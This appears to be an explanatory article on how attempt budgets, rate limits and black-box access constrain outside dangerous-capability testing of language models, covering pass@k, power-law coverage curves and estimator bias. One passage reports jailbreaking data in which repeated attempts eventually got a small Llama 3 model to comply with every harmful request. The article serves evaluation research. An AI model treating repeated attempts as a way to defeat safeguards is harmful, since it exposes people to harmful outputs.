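# How sampling budgets and rate limits constrain the testing of AI models from outside

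## Why the number of attempts matters when a model is tested from outside

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test what those models can do before selling them. Government institutes, non-profits, specialist firms and university groups also test them from outside. Some of these outside testers check for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers increasingly rely on their findings when judging whether a model is safe to release. In the basic method, the tester gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes.

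A test result depends partly on how many times the tester lets the model try each task. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the answer, so a prompt that fails now may succeed an hour later with nothing changed. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, but they cannot count on removing it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outputs vary even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most likely token, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests together. The International Network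 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide for outside testers.

### Attempts, verifiers and pass@k

An attempt, which many papers call a sample, is one complete run of a model on a task, from prompt to final answer. For a quiz question, that may be a single short reply. For an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, it is the whole run. When *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on fixing bugs in real software projects, it counted the entire back-and-forth between the model and its editing tools as one attempt. Each attempt was independent of the others.

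Testing also requires a verifier, a person or program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a proof checker, a human grader or, for code, a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

A model's chance of solving a task in one attempt can differ widely between tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems they wrote by hand, with about eight unit tests each. The paper shows three of these problems with the probability that a single attempt would pass, usually written p. For a function that adds one to every number in a list, p was 0.9. For a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, p was 0.17. The third problem gave Codex a function that scrambles a string in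 groups of three characters and asked for the function that unscrambles it, and p was 0.005, or one in 200. A tester who ran each problem once would most likely have recorded one success and two failures, although Codex could solve all three.

The measure that takes repetition into account is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its formula follows in two steps. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, and at least one success happens in every other case:

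pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 100 attempts and about 99% with 500. The table also includes tasks with p = 10% and p = 0.1%.

| Per-attempt success probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
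| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one success and a 37% chance of seeing none. Two careful teams could each make a hundred attempts with the same model, and one could report that the model solved the task while the other reported that it did not.

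The formula holds only if p stays the same from one attempt to the next and no attempt influences another. Fresh runs of an identical prompt come close to meeting these conditions. A tester who reads the failures and rewrites the prompt changes p, usually on purpose. Testers also don't know p beforehand, and Chen and colleagues point out that putting an estimate of p into the formula gives a biased answer. A set of tasks contains easy and hard ones, so the share that a model solves at least once (its coverage) rises along a different curve from the one the formula gives for a single p. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

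Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text a probability above zero would eventually solve every task. The question of whether a model can do a task therefore has no useful answer until someone specifies how many attempts it gets.

The right measure depends on who will use the model and for what. Someone who wants a program that exploits a flaw in widely used software can test each version on their own copy, throw away 499 failures and keep the one that works, so pass@500 is close to their real chance of success. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to learn whether they were any good, and has more reason to care about p itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to choose between pass@k, a plain average and other ways of combining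 attempts based on what they want to measure, and to document the choice. If evaluators report only that the model failed, readers can't tell which measure they used.

### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Giving a model extra attempts is one form of elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a finished model can give. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, access to tools, software that guides a model through a task in stages, several copies of a model that criticise one another, and generating many responses and choosing the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

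Under-elicitation occurs when testers don't draw out a model's full abilities, so the test result understates what it can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the developers who sign it to minimise under-elicitation in their tests. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), examples of how to comply include adjusting rate limits and the computing power that a model may use at test time. Testers can also overstate what a model can do if they keep tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score.

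METR (2024), a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, proposed that evaluators sort the failures that remain. "Spurious" failures have nothing to do with ability and disappear with a small fix. METR's examples include a wrongly set token limit that stops a run early, and a queue for a busy model that leaves an agent waiting until the thing it was working on has expired. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical idea. Trade-offs fall in between, where a change that helps on one task may hurt on others. Under METR's scheme, the evaluator either fixes the spurious failures and reruns the task or counts the run as a success, and still counts the real ones as failures. METR described this approach as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested experimentally.

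A task that a model completes in 1% of attempts does not fit METR's scheme well. If the model fails 99 times in 100 attempts, each failure may be real in METR's sense, meaning that the model took a wrong step that no bug or time-out caused. It would still be false to conclude that the model cannot do the task, and only more runs are needed to correct that conclusion.

### What testers can reach from outside

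Most outside testers work through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. Testers with only this channel have black-box access, which means they choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot see what happens in between. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which the software draws each token. White-box access shows them all of the internals, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and lets them retrain the model.

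In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain why black-box access is a weak basis for an audit. There are far too many possible inputs to search, so testers use rules of thumb to decide which ones matter, and the result reflects their choices. Failures that ordinary test questions do not trigger tend to stay hidden. Testers also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, so they cannot study a filter apart from the model behind it. The researchers concluded that readers need to know what access an auditor had to interpret an audit, and that audits meant to give close scrutiny need more than black-box access.

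These objections mostly concern which questions a tester thinks to ask. Black-box access also leaves testers short of answers to each question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that evaluators who can see the token probabilities can estimate a model's performance directly from them, without relying on sampled outputs. If the right answer is a single token and the model replies immediately, these evaluators can read p directly. They would still have to sample for a long program, which has countless correct versions. A black-box evaluator has to run the prompt many times and count the right answers even when the answer is a single token. Two years after Casper and colleagues wrote, Charnock and colleagues still found outside evaluators "often restricted to black-box access", although some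 recent evaluations had also let them read a model's written reasoning.

### Who the external evaluators are, and what caps their attempts

An external evaluator is any tester who does not work for the model's developer. Examples include UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, and the security firm Irregular. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Irregular has worked with UK AISI on cyber tests. Many of the other evaluators are university groups. Some evaluators arrange early access with the developer, while others wait for the public release and use the same service as any paying customer. Charnock and colleagues warn that the public product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and that rate limits may keep the results from reaching statistical significance.

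Either way, the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independent evaluation, along with freedom of judgement and the means to continue over time. It describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. No published record shows the Kenyan institute running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects that the paper also examines, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it never reached more than partial independence. Such teams may write excellent questions but can't decide how many times a model is tested on them.

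For evaluators who do run the models, money is the most familiar limit. Providers charge by the token, so 500 attempts cost roughly 500 times as much as one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects outside evaluators to be short of resources and advises them to weigh the number of attempts against the budget. It leaves open which good practices they should prioritize when they cannot follow them all.

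Providers limit how many requests or tokens an account may use per minute or per day, and access before release ends on a fixed date. Throughput multiplied by time therefore sets the maximum number of attempts, and a larger budget can't raise it unless the provider agrees to raise the limit.

Settings that the evaluator cannot change can also make each extra attempt less useful. Chen and colleagues tested Codex at different temperatures and found that higher ones worked better for large numbers of attempts per problem, because the outputs then differed more from one another. An evaluator whose interface fixes the temperature at a low value may pay for a hundred attempts and get many near-copies of the same wrong answer.

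The length of each attempt matters as well as the number. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one run, and long tasks reach that limit first. UK AISI has a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model it tested managed this with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI warns that a failure on a smaller budget may only mean that the budget was too small. Smaller budgets are sometimes enough. On a set of shorter cyber tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time, even on the longest tasks.

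An outside evaluator can see the same failures from a model that cannot do a task and from one that needed a few hundred more attempts or a longer run. A reported failure may therefore reflect the evaluator's budget as well as the model's ability.

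## How the share of tasks solved grows with the number of attempts

An evaluator who stops after ten attempts would like to know how many more tasks the next thousand might have solved. In 2024, Brown and colleagues ran open models up to 10,000 times on each problem and recorded how coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rose with the number of attempts. Several later explanations start from these measurements.

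The team used five sets of tasks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains harder ones, and the team drew 128 problems at random from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. CodeContests is a collection of competitive programming problems. SWE-bench Lite consists of real issues, such as bug reports, from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model must edit the code until the project's tests pass. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four sets. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than those models could accept, so the team switched to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money.

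DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the other tasks, GPT-4o beat both Llama models when each had one attempt, but both Llama models passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score with enough attempts. Even very weak models improved greatly with more attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a far smaller research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The MATH grader checked only the final answer, so some of Pythia-160M's successes may be lucky guesses.

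Single-attempt scores on this kind of benchmark have since risen considerably. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that three agents, each trained by a different method, solved between 35.9% and 41.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. The increase from 15.9% is only a rough measure of progress, because SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of GitHub issues, screened by human reviewers. These were also research agents, and the leading commercial models score well above them.

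Brown and colleagues then looked for a formula that would describe their curves. They fitted the logarithm of coverage as a power of k, the number of attempts. With the signs arranged so that both constants are positive, the formula is:

−log(coverage) ≈ c × k^(−s)

Coverage is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and the minus sign makes the left-hand side zero or positive. When coverage is high, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved (at 90% coverage it is 0.105, and the unsolved share is 0.1). The constant c sets where the curve starts, and the exponent s sets how fast the left-hand side falls. If s is 0.5, quadrupling the attempts halves the left-hand side. This kind of relationship is called a power law.

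The fit is useful but approximate, so it needs to be used with care. For Pythia-160M on MATH, a later fit to the same data gave c = 6.59 and s = 0.28. Those values imply coverage of 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000, whereas Brown and colleagues found 0.27% and 57%. They say that their curves are less exact than the laws relating a model's error to its training compute, and that the fit is worst on MiniF2F-MATH.

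Models from one family also traced similar curves. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, a small model's curve looked like a large one's moved to the right. If the larger model needs ten times as many attempts to go from solving 20% of tasks to solving 40%, the smaller one also needs roughly ten times as many, but it needs more attempts to reach 20% in the first place.

### One task against many

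The power law is odd because the chance of failing a single task on all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. If p had been 15.9% for every issue in SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model would have solved 99% of them within 27 attempts, but it had not solved 44% of them after 250.

To investigate this puzzle, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, returned to the data on Pythia models and MATH and plotted each of the 128 problems separately. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many prompts until a model complies with a request it should refuse. Those data covered 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. In both cases the power law appeared only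 in the average over the whole set, and for one of the jailbroken models it did not appear at all.

The early attempts solve the easy tasks, so tasks with p close to zero make up a larger share of those that remain. Each further attempt therefore solves a smaller fraction of the remaining tasks, even though p, the chance of solving a given task, is the same on every attempt.

A standard way to make this exact is to assume that p varies over the tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The density of tasks at a given p is:

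f(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

The beta function B(a, b) is the area under the numerator, so dividing by it makes the total probability 1. The smaller a is, the more tasks are near p = 0. The average value of p is a / (a + b), which is also the coverage at one attempt.

The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying (1 − p)^k by f(p) only raises the power of (1 − p) in the numerator, from b − 1 to b + k − 1. The area under the new numerator is B(a, b + k) by definition, so:

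1 − coverage = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

When k is large, this ratio is close to a constant multiplied by k^(−a). The sum over many exponentials is therefore approximately a power law. Its exponent is set by a, which governs how tasks cluster near zero, while b affects only the constant.

If a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the average p is 10%. The constant is about 2.06, so the approximate unsolved share after 100 attempts is 2.06 divided by 10, or 20.6%. The exact formula gives 20.2%. The table compares this case with one in which every task has a p of exactly 10% and another in which the average is still 10% but more tasks have a p near zero.

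| How p varies over the tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta, a = 0.5, b = 4.5 | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| Beta, a = 0.2, b = 1.8 | 10% | 34% | 57% | 73% | 83% |

An evaluator who made one attempt per task would get the same score in all three cases, apart from random variation. After a hundred attempts per task, the scores would differ by more than 40 percentage points.

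The same formula shows that the tasks left unsolved get harder on average with each attempt. After k attempts, the next attempt solves a fraction a / (a + b + k) of the remaining tasks. With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the first attempt solves 10% of the tasks, the second solves 8.3% of the remainder, and the 101st solves less than 0.5% of those still unsolved. If every task had a p of 10%, the fraction would stay at 10%.

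We can also estimate the unsolved share roughly without the beta function, because the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below 1/k. In the example with a = 0.5, about 23% of tasks have p below 1%, about 7% below 0.1%, and about 2% below 0.01%. These shares are close to the 20%, 7% and 2% of tasks that remain unsolved after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

Real data can look much like this. When Brown and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 model on MATH, 17.1% of the problems remained unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000.

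*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already used a beta distribution to explain Brown and colleagues' curves. Levi imagined an AI model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a different chance of failure for each item. Fitting the distribution to the measured curves gave an exponent of about 0.35, so halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts.

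Schaeffer and colleagues added a proof that the beta distribution is not essential. If the density of p, a task's chance of being solved in one attempt, behaves like p^(s−1) near zero, then the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts follows a power law with exponent s once k is large. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), a power law with exponent 1. If p is spread evenly between 5% and 15%, no task lies near zero, and the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially.

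Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks have this particular concentration of very hard tasks. The first is that people who build benchmarks try to include a range of difficulty, and the second is that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a tidy power law than an untidy curve. Neither would make the power law a property of language models as such. An evaluator who writes a dozen cyber tasks of similar difficulty has no reason to expect one.

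### How training changes the curve

The exponent also depends on the model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for the Pythia family on MATH, it rises with each increase in model size, from 0.19 at 70 million parameters to 0.37 at 12 billion. Halving the left-hand side of the power law would take about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and between six and seven times as many for the largest. So the curves within a family differ somewhat in shape, although on a plot they can look like one curve shifted sideways.

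Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, put training compute and the number of attempts into one equation. The team, at Apple, trained its own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, so that it knew the compute behind each one. It tested them on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex. If Q is the pass rate with k attempts and C is the training compute, the equation is:

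log(−log Q) = log A + α × log C + β × log k + δ × log C × log k

A, α, β and δ are constants that the team fitted to the data. For an existing model, C is fixed, and the equation reduces to the power law that Brown and colleagues used. The last term lets the slope in k change with training compute, and in the measurements the slope became steeper as compute grew. Extra training thus raised these models' scores on the first attempt and increased the gain from multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor.

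To test the equation, the team fitted it using only models trained with fewer than 6 × 10^21 arithmetic operations and at most 32 attempts, then predicted the results it had held back. The predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, or 7.9% of the true value, compared with 1.1 points on the data used for fitting. This is respectable, but the test covered only short programming problems and models much smaller than those that outside evaluators worry about.

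The equation sets no limit on how steep the curve can get. Levi (2026) argues in a later paper, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, that there should be one. The paper studies a simple linear model that can be solved with pen and paper, in which every item has some difficulty of its own that no amount of training removes. As training data grow, the exponent rises, then levels off at a value that depends only on how that difficulty is distributed. Until the exponent levels off, resources are better put into training, and afterwards into more attempts. Levi checked the prediction in simulations, on images that human labellers disagreed about, and in a small experiment with GSM8K. These results don't establish whether any commercial language model has reached the plateau, and the two accounts are consistent for models that haven't. Evaluators who rely on a curve measured on last year's model may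 therefore be using one that is too flat for this year's.

### When the curve flattens or fails

A power law brings coverage ever closer to 100%. Often something stops it first.

Some tasks may have a p of zero, or so close to zero that no budget would show the difference. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes how, as k grows without bound, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with p above zero and no longer reflects how reliably the model solves any of them. Levi's 2024 model allows for impossible tasks by multiplying the whole formula by a ceiling below 1. If a tenth of the tasks in the example with a = 0.5 were impossible, and the rest kept the same spread of p, coverage would be 72% at 100 attempts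 and 88% at 10,000, and would never pass 90%.

The ceiling may also come from the grader. Llama 3's larger version solved every GSM8K problem in the sample except one, and on that one the benchmark's own answer was wrong. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. Such tests can reject a good solution, but they can also pass some solutions by chance, and a model that makes 250 attempts gets many chances for that to happen. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which uses coverage at a large budget to probe the range of problems a model can solve, cautions that such measurements depend on the prompts, the decoder, the output limit and the grader.

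Coverage can also rise faster than a power law. In the jailbreaking data, attackers eventually broke through an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on every harmful request. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this model did not have many near-impossible requests to slow the average, so its coverage rose faster than that of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is the worrying departure for a tester looking for weaknesses in safeguards, because a power law fitted to other models would have understated the danger.

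Then there is the assumption that attempts are independent. Levi worked out an alternative version of his 2024 model in which they are not, and each new attempt adds less than the one before. The k attempts then count as an effective number:

effective k = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

With κ = 0, every attempt counts in full, while with κ = 0.5, a hundred attempts count as about 19 independent ones. Even with a single failure probability for all tasks, this version can match Brown and colleagues' curves well when k is large. The shape of the overall curve therefore cannot by itself show whether progress is slow because some tasks are very hard or because the attempts repeat one another. In Brown and colleagues' data, the reason is that some tasks are very hard, since they made each attempt separately and Schaeffer and colleagues' plots of single problems show the exponential fall expected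 from independent attempts.

Attempts are harder to treat as independent when an agent reads its earlier failures before trying again, which may make it less likely or more likely to repeat a mistake. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, exclude such methods from their analysis, along with jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. They also warn that power laws typically hold only when k, the number of attempts, is large, and that some sets of tasks may not follow one at all.

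Finally, a benchmark can run out of unsolved tasks. After 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama 3 model had solved 126 of 128 MATH problems (98.44%). With only two problems left unsolved, a single wrong answer key would visibly change the end of the curve. More attempts then provide little information about the model, and two models of quite different ability can look the same.

### Reasoning models and agents

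The 10,000-attempt curves for Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia describe models that mostly answered straight away. Many newer models receive further training to reason at length before they answer. This training raises the score on a single attempt but can lower coverage at large k, so that the original model, given enough attempts, solves problems that the further-trained one does not. Researchers call this coverage shrinkage. Many of them blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and may lead it to settle on the few lines of reasoning that produced them.

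Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace at least part of the problem to the training examples. They trained two small models to find paths through a network of linked variables. Each worked solution started at a fork and took the correct branch, although nothing in the text indicated which branch was correct. As training went on, the score on one attempt kept improving, while coverage at large k rose and then fell. The models had learned to commit to a branch with great confidence, whether it was right or not. When the researchers reversed the solutions so that there was no choice to make, both models reached near-perfect scores at every k and kept them.

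A second experiment used GSM8K, with half of the training solutions in ordinary prose and half in Python code. Coverage at large k fell sharply in later training if each problem appeared in only one style, but only slightly if each appeared in both, although the overall mix of styles was the same. The team also recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining, by making the model vary the first words of its answers. This means that p had fallen towards zero for the missing solutions but had not reached it.

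These models were small and the tasks simple, so the results do not establish how large the effect is in a commercial system. They do show that a ranking of models at one attempt may not hold at a thousand. If two models' curves cross, an evaluator whose budget is too small to reach the crossing will pick the wrong model as the more capable one at many attempts.

Measurements for agents cover far fewer attempts, since each attempt is a long run with tools. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses three attempts per task. Many of the agents tested failed all three attempts on roughly half the tasks. Agents typically succeeded on all three attempts for only a third to a half of the tasks they solved at least once.

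*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* reports results for up to eight attempts. The agent trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning solved 35.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, 43.4% with two, 48.8% with four and 53.8% with eight. Each doubling reduced the number of unsolved issues by about a tenth, roughly as a power law with a small exponent would. If every issue had had a 35.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, eight attempts would have solved 97% of them.

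The eight runs also show how widely the agent's success rate varied across issues. It solved 18.7% of the issues every time, 46.2% never, and the remaining third or so only sometimes. Its coverage at a thousand attempts would depend on the issues it never solved, and eight runs provide very little information about those. An issue that the agent had a 5% chance of solving on each attempt would go unsolved in all eight runs about two times out of three, and would then look the same as one it could never solve.

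## Estimating pass@k from the attempts already made

An evaluator can estimate pass@k for several values of k from one set of attempts. Suppose a model has made 200 attempts at a task and succeeded twice. To estimate pass@100, the evaluator could split the attempts into two batches of 100 and count the batches that contain a success. But the estimate would depend on where the successes happened to fall. It would be 50% if both were in the same batch and 100% if they were in different batches.

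In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues removed this element of luck by averaging over every possible batch of k attempts from the n made. Their method works for any k up to n and has become the standard way to report pass@k.

### The unbiased estimator

Let c be the number of successes among the n attempts at a task. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is the share of choices that contain at least one success:

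estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every choice must include a success and the estimate is 100%.

In the example, a random choice of 100 of the 200 attempts leaves out one of the successes with probability 100/200 and, if it does, leaves out the other with probability 99/199. It leaves out both 24.9% of the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true pass@k. Any k attempts chosen without looking at the results will all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of k-attempt sets in which every attempt fails is also (1 − p)^k. This holds even though the sets overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

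A more obvious method is to take c/n as p and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With two successes in 200 attempts, this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This is the chance of finding at least one success in a hundred draws from the 200 attempts if the evaluator puts each attempt back before drawing the next. Some attempts then come up more than once, so the hundred draws include only about 79 different attempts on average. Redrawing an old failure adds no new chance of success, while a fresh attempt would.

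A tester who makes 200 attempts on a model with p = 1% will not always see two successes. When they do, the plug-in estimate matches the model's true pass@100 of 63%, which can make it look like the better method. The table lists other success counts the tester may see and the pass@100 estimate each method would give.

| Successes in 200 attempts | Chance of this result if p = 1% | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
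|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 27% | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 18% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | 9% | 94% | 87% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 97% or more | 92% or more |
| Average over all results | | 63% | 55% |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because pass@k rises more slowly as p increases. One success fewer than expected lowers the estimate by 24 points, while one more raises it by only 15.

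On a single task this bias hardly matters, because both estimates are typically off by almost 30 points by chance. Averaged over a hundred such tasks, the chance error falls to about 3 points, but the plug-in estimate is still nearly 9 points too low. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also warn that results can seem better because the tester made more attempts, so two teams using the plug-in method with different budgets could report different scores for the same model. The bias is small when successes are common and k is far below n. With 50 successes in 200 attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass@10 is 94.4% and the unbiased estimate is 94.8%.

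Computing the unbiased estimate directly can fail because the binomial coefficients are so large. C(2000, 1000) has 601 digits, about twice as many as ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Most of the factors cancel, however, and leave one term for each success:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For n = 200, c = 2 and k = 100, this is (1 − 100/199) × (1 − 100/200). Chen and colleagues' published code multiplies the terms one by one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an alternative that adds the terms' logarithms and takes the exponential of the sum.

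For a set of tasks, the evaluator estimates pass@k for each task and then averages the estimates, as described in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). Pooling the attempts first would treat every task as having the same success probability, which overstates pass@k when some tasks are harder than others.

The proof assumes the evaluator fixed n in advance. Testers who want to save money may stop at the first success, which makes c/n too high on average. For a task with p = 1%, c/n would average about 4.7%.

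The estimator is also undefined when k exceeds n. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that success counts from n attempts per task generally do not determine pass@k for these larger values of k, however many tasks there are. This limit has long been tighter for models behind an API. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the developers of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, made 200 attempts per problem with open models but only 20 with API models, so they could estimate pass@100 directly only for the open models.

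### How noisy the estimate is

When k equals n, there is only one way to choose k attempts, so the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. It is 0 with probability (1 − p)^n. A quantity that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), which here gives:

variance = (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n)

The standard deviation of the pass@k estimate is 48 percentage points when p = 1% and n = k = 100. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the last point of a pass@k curve is noisier for this reason.

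Extra attempts help because they allow averaging over many choices of k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance by asking how much these choices overlap. Two choices that share r attempts contain 2k − r different ones, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared none, the probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance is the average of this difference over all pairs of choices:

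variance = sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

Here w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the probability that two random choices of k attempts from the n share exactly r attempts. When k = n, both choices contain all n attempts, and the formula reduces to the previous one.

For a per-attempt success rate of p = 1% and k = 100, the standard deviation of the pass@k estimate falls from 48 percentage points with 100 attempts to 30 with 200 and 12 with 1,000. Splitting the 200 attempts into two fixed batches would have given 34, so the further drop to 30 requires no additional attempts.

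Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) objected in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k has no closed-form variance and that testers must use simulation instead. Milletarì and Kundu's formula does provide a closed form, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. But the tester doesn't know p and has to substitute c/n. If no attempt succeeded, the calculated error is exactly zero, even though the true p may well be above zero.

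### Few attempts or few tasks

A benchmark score has two sources of uncertainty. A handful of attempts per task leaves each p uncertain, and a handful of tasks may not represent the wider range of tasks that the evaluator cares about. For the average success rate over M tasks with n attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance as:

variance = [τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n] / M

Here τ² is the variance of p across tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the term divided by n, while more tasks shrink both terms. The same split applies to pass@k if τ² is the variance of 1 − (1 − p)^k across tasks and the variance from the previous section replaces p(1 − p)/n.

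They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, the average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Someone who wrongly treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have calculated a standard error of 2.5 points. According to the formula, making 100 attempts per task instead of 20 would lower the expected standard error only from 6.8 to 6.5 points. Using the original 400 attempts on 400 different tasks would lower it to 2.5.

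Whether to include τ² in the sum depends on the claim. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model does on these 20 tasks can drop it, and can then make the error as small as desired by running enough attempts. An evaluator making a claim about cyber attacks in general has to include it, and running more attempts will not make up for a badly chosen set of tasks.

Evaluators often estimate the full uncertainty with a bootstrap, recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* resamples whole tasks to test whether a difference between two models would hold on a different set of tasks. It uses the same resample for both models, so that a draw of unusually hard tasks affects both.

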